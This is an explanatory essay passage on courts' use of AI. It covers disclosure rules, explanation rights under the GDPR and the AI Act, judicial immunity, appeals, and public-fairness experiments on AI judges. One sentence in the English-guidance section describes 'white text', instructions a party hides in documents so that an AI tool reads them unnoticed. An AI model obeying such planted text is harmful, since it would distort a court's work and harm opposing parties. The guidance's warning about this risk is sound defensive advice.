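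Outside the EU, the rules are shorter but rest on the same principle. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, that its output is for reference only and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which regulates the courts there, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution allows judges to use generative AI as an aid but not as an autonomous decision-maker. UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, also call for human oversight.

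In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". It is for the senior judges who work with officials on adopting AI, so individual judges have to rely on separate guidance from October 2025. That guidance makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*. It also warns them about "white text", which is instructions that a party hides in a document so that an AI tool reads them but a person doesn't notice them.

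Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* reports that the English guidance accepts AI for summarising large bodies of text but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. American federal judges, however, reported that legal research was their most common use of AI. The English preference is not obviously safer, because a judge can look up a case that an AI tool recommends but may never find out what a summary omitted.

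Colombia's Constitutional Court has gone further than most by applying the principle to a real judgment. In a case about whether an autistic boy's family had to pay towards his therapy, a judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT several legal questions and put the answers in his ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Court held that he had not violated due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It also ordered the body that runs Colombia's courts to issue guidance on AI.

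A judge who let a model decide a case would violate all these rules, but the rules give much less guidance on whether a judge may sign a model's draft after reading it for six minutes and finding it reasonable.

### Telling the parties

EU law already contains a disclosure duty that might cover judgments. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they used it. As Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, this duty has applied since August 2026, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. A published judgment could well qualify because it tells people how a court interprets the law.

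However, the duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who reads and signs a draft can probably claim this exception. It is unclear how carefully she has to read the draft, and a court might have to decide whether only correcting the spelling counts as review.

Article 26(11) will be more demanding when it takes effect. A court will have to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, even if a judge has reviewed its draft. Until then, some consumers may have better protection in out-of-court disputes than people have in court. In 2025 the EU amended its rules on these consumer disputes. Once member states have put the changes into national law, the parties must be told of any automated means used in deciding the dispute and can ask for a human to review the outcome.

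National rules differ more on disclosure than on human decision-making. Colombia's Constitutional Court told judges to make clear that they used AI, how far they used it and where its output appears. The English guidance doesn't generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Brazil's resolution lets the judge decide whether to mention generative AI in the ruling, but requires the court's internal system to record its use automatically for monitoring and audit.

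A Dutch case shows how disclosure can help a losing party. In June 2024 a judge in Gelderland had to value a homeowner's loss from solar panels that no longer produced as much electricity. The judge wrote that the estimates of the panels' lifespan and the average electricity price came partly from ChatGPT. Both figures affected the sum, and the losing party knew from the disclosure which numbers to check and why they might be wrong. Without it, a reader might have assumed that the numbers came from the evidence.

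### A judge who adopts a draft and says nothing

Suppose a judge in an EU country hears a tenant's late appeal in December 2026. A drafting tool sold to courts generates a proposed decision dismissing the appeal. The judge reads it, rewrites two paragraphs, keeps the rest and signs it without mentioning the tool.

The tenant might first ask whether a machine decided her case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The rule still applies if a human approves the result without really reviewing it. According to European data-protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The judge has both, and she rewrote part of the draft, so her ruling probably isn't solely automated.

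The Court of Justice complicated this answer in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores but left banks to decide who got a loan. In almost all cases, banks refused applicants with low scores. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even if the bank formally makes the final decision.

By the same reasoning, an AI draft might count as an automated decision if judges adopted nearly everything the tool proposed. One adopted draft wouldn't prove that they did, so the tenant would need the court's records to find out what happened to the tool's other drafts. It is also unclear how far the Court would extend a ruling about credit scores to judges, who have a legal duty to decide independently.

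If the decision is automated, the tenant has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract because of her credit score. It held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone isn't enough. It may help to show how different personal data would have changed the result, much as a counterfactual test does. For the tenant, this could mean learning whether the tool would have let her appeal proceed if she had filed on day 29. A plausible account written afterwards shouldn't meet the Court's standard, because it might not describe what was actually applied.

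If the decision isn't automated, the tenant has to rely on the AI Act. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can still apply when a judge is involved. The tenant must believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and losing a chance to keep her home would presumably qualify. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

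She would learn from a good answer that the tool proposed the dismissal and wrote most of the reasons, and whether the judge had read the file before seeing those reasons. The judgment already gave her the main elements of the decision, which are that she filed late and that the statute has no exception for illness. Article 86 does not clearly require the court to explain why the tool proposed dismissal.

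The rights to an explanation under the GDPR and the AI Act leave a gap. The GDPR entitles people to a fuller account of how the system reached its result, but only if no human made a meaningful decision. The AI Act applies when a human did decide, but the explanation can be limited to the tool's role. A judge who partly relies on a draft may therefore never have to explain why the system produced that draft, even though those reasons could have decided the case.

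The tenant may have trouble using even the narrower right in 2026. Article 86 wasn't postponed, and *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, confirms that the Act's general starting date still holds for provisions without their own dates. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A court could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so it doesn't have to explain anything. It could also argue that its tool is an older system that has until 2030 to comply. The tenant could answer that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have listed it with the postponed provisions. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose, but the court's argument has reasonable support in the text.

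Her position would be weaker still if the judge had used an ordinary chatbot, because its developer probably didn't intend it for courts. If she had been a defendant in a criminal case, a separate EU directive would have applied instead of the GDPR. Whichever right she has, she is unlikely to use it, because the judgment gives her no reason to suspect that the judge used AI.

### Suing the judge

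In the United States, a person who loses a case generally can't sue the judge for damages, even if the judge was wrong or malicious. T. Matthew Phillips, a California-licensed lawyer representing himself, tried to get around this immunity in a dispute over motions in a Nevada family court. He alleged that the judge, Mari Parlade, had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule on his case. A federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed his suit in August 2026.

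Judicial immunity doesn't cover acts that aren't judicial or acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction", such as a family judge trying a murder case. Phillips tried to use both exceptions, arguing that a ruling made without any human thought isn't a judicial act and that Parlade had stepped outside her jurisdiction by delegating the whole ruling.

Navarro applied the usual test, which Berman (2026) quotes in full in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*. Courts consider whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a pending case and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, and the ruling concerned Phillips's own case. Navarro noted that Phillips had cited no authority for his claim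 about jurisdiction.

Navarro decided only that Phillips couldn't sue for damages, even if his allegation that Parlade had used AI was true. She didn't find that it was true, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports it. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that Navarro also didn't rule that a judge may hand a case to a machine.

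The test for immunity doesn't depend on how the judge reached her decision. A test that did would probably be worse. Immunity exists so that judges can rule against people without fearing that they will sue. If an allegation of AI use were enough to remove it, anyone who lost could make one, and judges would have to spend their time proving that they had thought for themselves. Judges who are immune from lawsuits can still lose their jobs, as James Shull did after he tossed a coin in a custody case.

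The company that made the AI tool may be easier to sue, at least in theory. In *Burton v. Infinity Capital Management*, the federal appeals court for Nevada refused absolute immunity to a lawyer who had prepared an order for a judge to sign (Thomas, 2017, Courthouse News). The majority reasoned that whoever prepares an order chooses its language and tone, but only the judge who signs it exercises the court's authority. A dissenting judge thought that the lawyer had in effect been working as a law clerk and deserved the same protection.

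Under the majority's reasoning, a company whose software drafts orders would struggle to claim a judge's immunity. But anyone suing it would still have to show that the company owed them a duty and caused their loss. The company would argue that a judge had read the draft and chosen to sign it.

Since the Court of Justice's *Köbler* ruling in 2003, a person in the EU who is harmed by a court's decision can claim against the state if the court was one of last resort and manifestly breached EU law. A wrong decision about a tenant's deadline under national law would not normally meet this high threshold.

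### What an appeal or a retrial can repair

For most people, the useful remedy is an appeal. How much it can fix depends partly on whether the AI got the law or the facts wrong. US appeal courts decide legal questions afresh but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. If the judge adopts a draft with both kinds of mistake, the appeal judges can correct its reading of a statute, but they will usually defer to a wrong finding of fact, such as that a landlord didn't know about damp.

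Appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact largely because the judge saw the witnesses and worked through the evidence. That reason is much weaker if a model wrote the findings and the judge only skimmed them. A close parallel in American law is when a judge copies findings written by the winning side's lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised this practice but held that copied findings are still the court's own and get the same deference. If courts treat AI drafts the same way, a model's factual error will be as hard to overturn as one made by a judge who listened to the whole trial. The parallel is imperfect, because the other side's lawyers can often respond to proposed findings, whereas nobody outside the judge's chambers sees an AI draft.

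Copying from lawyers has already brought AI errors into a judgment, so even a judge who doesn't use AI can issue a ruling containing hallucinated law. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because the order relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeal court sent the case back and fined the lawyer.

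In October 2025 an Argentine appeal court annulled a conviction over the trial judge's use of AI and ordered a new trial before a different judge. The first judge, in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, had sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. His written judgment included a note in Spanish that the section was re-edited and "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges couldn't tell how much of the reasoning was his own.

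The Colombian and Argentine judges both put a chatbot's words into a judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court let the judgment stand because it was satisfied that the judge had decided the case before using the chatbot. The Argentine conviction was overturned, and there was no reliable evidence of what the judge had thought before he used the tool. A dated note of his provisional view might have preserved the conviction or shown that it was right to overturn it. A retrial also has drawbacks, because witnesses forget things and the victim has to testify again even if the first verdict was correct.

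Disciplining a judge can deter misuse but doesn't change the result for the parties. Brazil's National Council of Justice opened an inquiry in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. A litigant who lost because of such a ruling would still need to appeal, and the deadline might pass long before the inquiry ended.

### The cost of being open about it

A judge who talks openly about AI can also face consequences for it, as Xavier Rodriguez did. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who lets AI draft some rulings after he has decided them, had blocked a state law against paid "vote harvesting", meaning in-person efforts to win votes in the presence of a ballot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him. Jones (2026) wrote in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* that his analysis was too hypothetical, that the law wasn't unconstitutionally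 vague and that he had no power to issue the order against state officials.

Jones attached a footnote about AI to a sentence that begins "Shoddy hypothetical analysis". She noted that the trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI on some aspects of a case about Texas election law, then wrote, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." She quoted Senator Grassley's view that AI must not replace legal judgment and added that the public must not come to believe that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

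Zeller, a lawyer for an AI security company, says in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the footnote was unfair to Rodriguez. According to the newspaper account Zeller quotes, Rodriguez and his clerks spent ten months on the case, reviewed testimony from more than 70 witnesses and issued a 140-page opinion before he ran the evidence through an AI tool out of curiosity. The tool produced draft findings within minutes. If that account is right, AI can't have influenced that opinion. But Rodriguez has used AI ever since, and he issued several rulings on the same Texas law, so the article doesn't settle whether he used AI in the others.

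The Fifth Circuit's legal reasons for reversing Rodriguez don't depend on the footnote. The footnote affects other judges, who can see that he gave an interview and had his work linked to AI in a published opinion without evidence that he had used AI for that work. A judge who said nothing would have avoided this. Critics of mandatory disclosure expect the same effect on a larger scale, with judges secretly using AI on their own phones if admitting to it invites suspicion. That would be worse than the present situation because a court can't check or log tools it doesn't know about.

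Critics also worry that notices about AI will prompt pointless appeals. If a notice led 600 more people a year to appeal and 30 of those appeals uncovered a real error, judges would hear 20 extra appeals for each error they corrected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the errors, since 30 wrongful evictions matter more than 30 miscalculated fees. These numbers are invented, and estimating the real ones would require comparing similar cases with and without a notice. Courts could limit pointless appeals by requiring appellants to identify a specific mistake, not just object to the use of AI.

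The argument for disclosure is that people can't challenge something they don't know about. The Argentine conviction was overturned because the judge failed to delete a line, but a careful judge who adopts a subtly mistaken draft leaves no such trace. The tenant's right to an explanation does little for her if she never learns that she has it.

A duty to disclose every use of AI would be too broad. Legal databases now include AI search, so the notice would appear on nearly every judgment and people would soon ignore it. Many judges would also unintentionally misreport whether they had used AI, as some apparently did in the American survey. And Neals couldn't have disclosed his intern's use of ChatGPT, because nobody had told him about it.

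Brazil's automatic records don't depend on anyone's memory, at least for tools that the court provides, but they don't help a tenant who can't see them. A better rule would combine the records with a notice to the parties whenever AI proposed the outcome or wrote part of the reasons. The notice should also state whether the judge had reached a view before seeing the AI's answer. The Colombian ruling survived because the judge had done so, and a notice saying only "prepared with the help of AI" would not have told the family that.

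## Whether strong but unexplained performance weakens courts

A notice that AI wrote part of a ruling helps the losing party look for mistakes, but it may also make her trust the court less, even if the ruling is right. Courts depend on that trust because they have few means of their own to enforce rulings and mostly rely on the people who lose to comply, for example by paying or moving out. An AI tool that decides well but can't explain its decisions could make people more or less willing to comply.

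### Credibility and legitimacy

A court's credibility is the public's and the parties' belief that its decisions deserve to be accepted. Its legitimacy is its right to decide, whether or not people believe it has that right. A court whose judges secretly take bribes may have plenty of credibility but no legitimacy. An honest court may keep its legitimacy but lose its credibility if a newspaper falsely accuses it of bribery.

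Some papers use these terms differently. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) treats legitimacy as a matter of perception, so its legitimacy scores measure credibility in the sense used here. *Algocracy in the Judiciary* (Flórez Rojas, 2025) distinguishes legitimacy, trust and trustworthiness, which is an institution's capacity to deserve trust. It argues that courts lose public confidence when their AI systems are opaque or inherit biased data, or when judges delegate to them without control. Its case studies from five countries suggest how this can happen but don't show how often it does.

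Surveys can measure credibility. They can't establish legitimacy, because a large majority can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair.

### An argument that courts lose either way

The worry about AI that performs well without a trustworthy explanation can take the form of a dilemma:

1. People accept court decisions partly because courts give reasons that anyone can inspect.
2. AI matches or beats judges on the available tests.
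3. Nobody can inspect the real grounds of an AI's decision.
4. A court that adopts AI therefore rests its authority on a track record instead of on reasons.
5. A court that refuses AI looks less accurate than a tool anyone can consult.

So courts lose credibility whether they adopt AI or refuse it.

The argument is clear, and each of its five premises is somewhat plausible. But the conclusion follows only if all five are true and courts have no option between adopting AI and refusing it.

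### Juries give no reasons

Juries in English and American criminal trials do not explain their verdicts, even when a conviction can lead to life in prison, yet people widely accept those verdicts. Hardly anyone reads judgments either, so perhaps courts need reasons less than lawyers think.

The best reply is that juries have other safeguards. Jurors are ordinary citizens whom the government didn't pick for their views. They hear the evidence in open court, a judge explains the law, and the lawyers can object to a juror who seems biased. A jury also disbands after one case, so its quirks don't affect later ones. A model has almost none of these safeguards. A company built it, a court manager may have written its instructions, and it could decide 20,000 cases with the same quirk.

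Juries show that people can accept a decision without reasons, so the word "partly" in premise 1 is justified. But juries are not evidence that accuracy can replace reasons, because people accept their verdicts even though courts keep no record of how often they are right. Journalists, lawyers and appeal judges read some of the judgments that hardly anyone else reads, and the rest of us may trust courts partly because somebody could check them.

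### Test results and headlines

AI's best results come from tests with agreed facts and clear rules, such as the car accident case that GPT-5 decided correctly every time. Those tests left out witnesses, and hard cases have no agreed correct answer to score against. These limits are a strong objection to the claim that AI is already a better judge than humans.

It does less damage to an argument about credibility, because credibility depends on what people believe. Someone who reads that AI beat federal judges won't necessarily ask how the researchers scored the South Dakota cases. More results like this will follow. Posner and Saran mention a study in which law professors preferred an LLM's answers to students' contract law questions over answers by other law professors. They also complain that many studies never make clear what it means for a model to perform "competently", but a headline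 is too short to include that caveat. Premise 2 therefore claims too much about AI, but people may still come to believe it.

### Volokh's persuasive machine

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by its output, even if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, as we would a program that reliably diagnoses illnesses. For a judge, he argues, the right output is a persuasive opinion.

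He proposes a blind contest, which he names after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Ten average judges and a program each write opinions in, say, ten cases. A panel of ten experts reads them without knowing who wrote which, and reports which ones persuade them. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, it is good enough, because the average judge is the one it would replace. (For a supreme court, the comparison would be with the usual candidates for that job.)

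Volokh evaluates opinions by whether they persuade rather than whether they are correct, because lawyers disagree about what is correct and often think several answers are defensible. If an opinion persuades an expert, she has concluded that its result is right, by whatever standard she uses.

Volokh's proposed program would decide a case by writing a persuasive opinion for each possible result, then choosing the one it predicted would be most persuasive. He would first use it as an assistant whose drafts a judge reviews, and let it decide cases if judges consistently adopted those drafts. He limits this test to questions of law and applying law to facts, because fact-finding needs a different test. He also worries about hackers and litigants who learn to exploit glitches.

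Volokh thinks an AI judge would have to give opinions to be credible, even more than a human judge does. So he agrees with the other side that people want reasons, and denies only that the reasons have to be the ones that produced the result.

His test does worst in hard cases. The program could write two good opinions, one for the tenant and one for the landlord, and rule for the landlord because his scored a fraction higher. The tenant might reasonably object to losing her home because one opinion was slightly better written. Volokh could correctly answer that human judges also rule for whichever side persuades them, but anyone who reads only the winning opinion can't tell how close the other one came. A simpler version in the same essay avoids this problem by having the AI write an opinion for each result and a judge read them all and choose. I expect this would keep most of the benefit,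 since the judge still doesn't have to write anything.

The contest also has the experts read opinions one at a time, so a model that treated tenants with foreign names more harshly could still pass. Volokh could add a test that swaps the names. The evaluation would still use only outputs, but persuasion would no longer be the only criterion.

Persuasive writing may also become weaker evidence of careful work. *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re, 2024) predicts that AI will make opinions easier to produce and spread them more evenly, and that courts will enter a sort of arms race as AI upsets the existing supply of persuasive ability. A carefully argued opinion currently suggests that somebody spent days on the case. Readers will learn much less from such an opinion once AI can write one for any result within a minute.

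### Results that need no explanation

Mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI without knowing how the AI found it, because a program such as Lean can check whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem holds, even if the AI found its approach by luck. People still have to confirm that the statement they gave the program is the one they meant to prove, but that is usually far less work than following the proof.

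The checker makes the explanation unnecessary because it can tell a right answer from a wrong one without trusting whoever produced it. Courts have nothing this good, but they do have several weaker checks:

- The other side's lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes, and will often catch a false quotation. Many tenants have no lawyer.
- An appeal court can test the stated argument. It can't confirm the result independently in a hard case, and its judges might be using the same model.
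- Later events can show that a prediction was wrong, as when a released defendant misses a hearing. Most rulings don't predict anything.
- Old cases with agreed answers can show how often a model gets the law right. A perfect record on counting days says little about whether illness is a good reason for filing late.

Checks such as a tested record and a right of appeal work best where the law is clear, and so do AI models. In a routine deadline case, these checks might be a decent basis for accepting an unexplained result. In a hard case they are weak, and the court can offer the losing party little besides its reasons.

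### Having your day in robot court

Researchers have asked members of the public how fair they find AI judges. In the best-known study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on American adults in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Each participant read one of three stories in which a decision goes against a man called John Smith. In the first, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In the second, he is denied bail on a marijuana charge. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller with a weak heart dies during his robbery. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart that showed how much each factor mattered and what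 would have changed the result. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change in average fairness rating | First experiment (1,710 people, all three stories) | Second experiment (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable instead of not | +0.305 | +0.295 |

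All six effects are statistically significant. The penalty for the algorithm in the second experiment is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, judging from the published standard errors.

These experiments come close to testing the argument itself, because the stories described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, with or without an explanation. Leaving out the explanation lowered scores by about 0.3 points, with no clear difference between the algorithm and the human. This supports premise 1 only up to a point, because the experiments tested a flowchart of how the decision-maker reached the result, not written reasons of the kind judges give.

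A hearing helped the algorithm too. In the second experiment, the gains from a hearing and an interpretable decision add up to 0.582 points, almost exactly the penalty for being an algorithm, so an algorithm with both scored about as well as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm, because human judges can also hold hearings and give interpretable decisions, and then the gap returns.

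To find out why people preferred the human in the bail story, the researchers estimated how much of the gap each of four beliefs accounted for. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29.3% and doubts about its thoroughness for 27.3%. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for 12.0%, and the belief that he had less of a voice for only 2.0%. So people seem to have doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading that it was very accurate. If a good track record eventually removed that doubt, part of the gap might close. The estimates depend on a strong assumption that the researchers say they can't verify, roughly that nothing else shaped both people's beliefs and their ratings.

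The type of case mattered more than who decided it. In the published figures, the algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence scored about 4.4, while the human arbitrator who refused his refund scored about 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have thought John deserved the refund but not much mercy for the robbery, in which case some of them were rating the outcome.

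### A human signature closes most of the gap

Courts are much more likely to give judges an AI assistant than to replace them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, therefore added a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. This eliminated the fairness gap across two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the work, reports that the researchers also compared thorough and brief reviews by the judge, and that even a brief review was enough to eliminate the gap.

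A court might lose no public esteem when a judge approves forty AI drafts in an afternoon, so public opinion may not keep judges careful. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Other studies partly agree. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports that 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair but viewed joint human and AI decisions much like human ones. A sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. Fine and colleagues, however, had 1,800 people read about bail and sentencing decisions and found that judges who relied on their own expertise generally scored higher on legitimacy than judges who used AI. The studies worded their scenarios differently, and the results may differ because "expertise" sounds like a virtue that the judge using AI lacks. Testing this would require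 an experiment with both sets of wording.

Reactions also differ by race. In the study by Fine and colleagues, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and saw them as fairer. In the earlier version of the 2026 experiments, the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White participants. In the final version, human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, but ethnic minorities approved of AI more than the majority did.

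A likely reason is that people compare AI with the judges they know. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who already expects unfair treatment has less to lose by accepting AI. The same AI tool could therefore lower a court's credibility in one neighbourhood and raise it in another.

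### What survey stories leave out

Participants in the robot-court experiments read about John Smith's case and were not at risk of losing their own homes. About a fifth of them couldn't correctly recall whether John had a hearing, which a real defendant would hardly forget. The experiments may therefore understate how much a hearing matters.

Participants also read in the stories that the algorithm was accurate and, in some versions, that its flowchart showed how it had decided. Real litigants can't establish either. A false explanation that looked just as clear would presumably have raised the ratings by the same amount. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that courts could use hearings and explanations to placate people without making anything fairer.

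People with something at stake may judge differently. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment about redistributing money between participants. Over 60% chose an algorithm rather than a human to make the decision, but participants rated decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mostly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness. The experiment didn't involve a court, but litigants also judge a procedure after learning how its outcome affects them.

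A fairness rating doesn't show whether someone would pay the judgment, appeal it or ignore it. A better test would randomly assign willing parties in small money claims to a human judge, an AI with human review or an AI alone, then count payments and appeals. That test would still cover only people who had agreed to take part, in one country, before any scandal. All the experiments measure reactions to a single decision, whereas a court's reputation depends on years of decisions.

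### Adopting some AI and refusing the rest

I think the most serious gap in the argument is that premises 4 and 5 treat adopting AI as a yes-or-no choice. A court could instead let the judge decide and write her own reasons, and use AI to look for documents and precedents she has missed. Her reasons would still support the decision, and critics couldn't say that the court had ignored a useful tool.

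Courts may not keep their use of AI limited. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, tells trial lawyers that AI can already read both sides' papers and draft a competent ruling, and that overburdened courts will probably find this irresistible. If the public is as tolerant of brief reviews as the experiments suggest, it won't do much to stop them.

That tolerance weakens premise 4, because a court could adopt AI, let the judge's role shrink to a glance and a signature, and keep its credibility. If the court's right to decide depends on a judge actually deciding, it would have lost some legitimacy, but surveys would not detect the loss. The court could then lose both credibility and legitimacy in a scandal.

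Refusing AI also looks less damaging than premise 5 suggests. Judges know that people can consult a model. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court asked, "do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?" The blog expects the question to make lawyers even more hesitant to admit using AI, so it probably wasn't a recommendation. But a court looks worse than a tool only if people believe that the tool is more accurate, and participants in the robot-court experiments didn't. Their views may well have changed since 2021. Even if people now think the tool is more accurate, a court that gives honest reasons can use them to answer a critic who prefers the machine's result, while a court with only a track record must rely on that record being better.

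### Coming to want a different kind of justice

Using AI could also change what people want from a court. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which puts standardisation above discretion. They expect AI to push the law towards codified justice. AI offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, so people come to value those more. Discretion then starts to look like a defect, which makes AI even more attractive.

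The law might change to suit AI. Suppose murder requires a "malignant heart", which calls for a moral judgment about the killer. If AI handled the measurable parts of a criminal case accurately and cheaply, that requirement could start to seem distracting and inefficient. Legislators could then redefine murder in terms that a model can apply.

Re and Solow-Niederman worry that in this future the legal system could become harder to understand, more dependent on data, more alienating and more disillusioning. Disillusionment could reach even courts that never use AI. Someone who learns from the war-crimes experiment that judges favoured a likeable defendant may trust her local judge less. Some of that loss of trust would be deserved, where people had trusted a court only because nobody had tested its judges.

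If their prediction is right, premise 1 could become false, because people who wanted consistency above all might stop asking for reasons. That would remove the dilemma, but it wouldn't help the tenant in hospital. Her court would dismiss late appeals quickly and uniformly, and fewer people would think anything had gone wrong.

Dividing the work between humans and AI might slow the change, though Re and Solow-Niederman think each such response has its own problems. They see most promise in governments doing more to shape the market for AI justice. Their account is a forecast from 2019, and the surveys so far can't confirm it because they measure what people think of AI judges, not whether using AI judges changes what people value.

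### Three models against one judge

Suppose a statute excuses late appeals for "good reason". A judge dismisses the late appeal of a tenant who was in hospital on the day of the deadline, writing that the tenant's sister could have filed the form. The tenant's nephew gives the papers to three leading models and gets the same answer from each, that the tenant should have won. He posts the answers online.

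The answers are worth little until someone knows what he typed. He may have left out the landlord's best document, or kept prompting a model until its answer matched his view. The court or a journalist could ask for the full conversations and rerun the case with both sides' papers and neutrally worded prompts.

Suppose the three models still side with the tenant. To estimate how likely it is that the judge was wrong, imagine 1,000 losing parties who run the same careful test. Suppose the judge was wrong in 100 of their cases and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If the models erred independently, all three would side with the loser in about 73 of the 100 wrongly decided cases (0.9³) and about 1 of the 900 correctly decided ones (0.1³). The judge would then be wrong in about 99% of the cases where all three models sided with the loser.

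But models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all three go wrong together in 8% of cases, and each goes wrong separately in another 2%. All three would then side with the loser in about 86 of the wrongly decided cases and 72 of the correctly decided ones. The chance that the judge was wrong falls to 86 out of 158, or about 54%, although the nephew's post looks just as impressive as it would if the models' errors were independent.

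If "good reason" is a hard question, even 54% is too precise, because there is no agreed answer to check the judge's against. The models may simply share a tendency to excuse illness.

An appeal court should therefore read the models' arguments and ignore the score. If a model found a precedent that patients don't have to rely on relatives, and the judge overlooked it, the tenant has good grounds for appeal, just as she would if she had found it in a library. If the models only weighed the same facts differently, she can still challenge the judge's reason, for example, if her sister lives abroad.

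Suppose that a fourth model had dismissed the tenant's appeal, and that the court's main defence was the model's 95% accuracy on old cases. The three models that disagreed with it might have equally good records. The fourth model could have written the same sentence about the sister, but disproving that sentence might not affect the actual basis for the decision. A human judge's stated reason may not be her real one either, as the war-crimes experiment suggests, but the court would have someone who could reconsider it. With the model, the court could run the case again or use a fifth model, but it would then have to explain to the tenant why the new answer should count.
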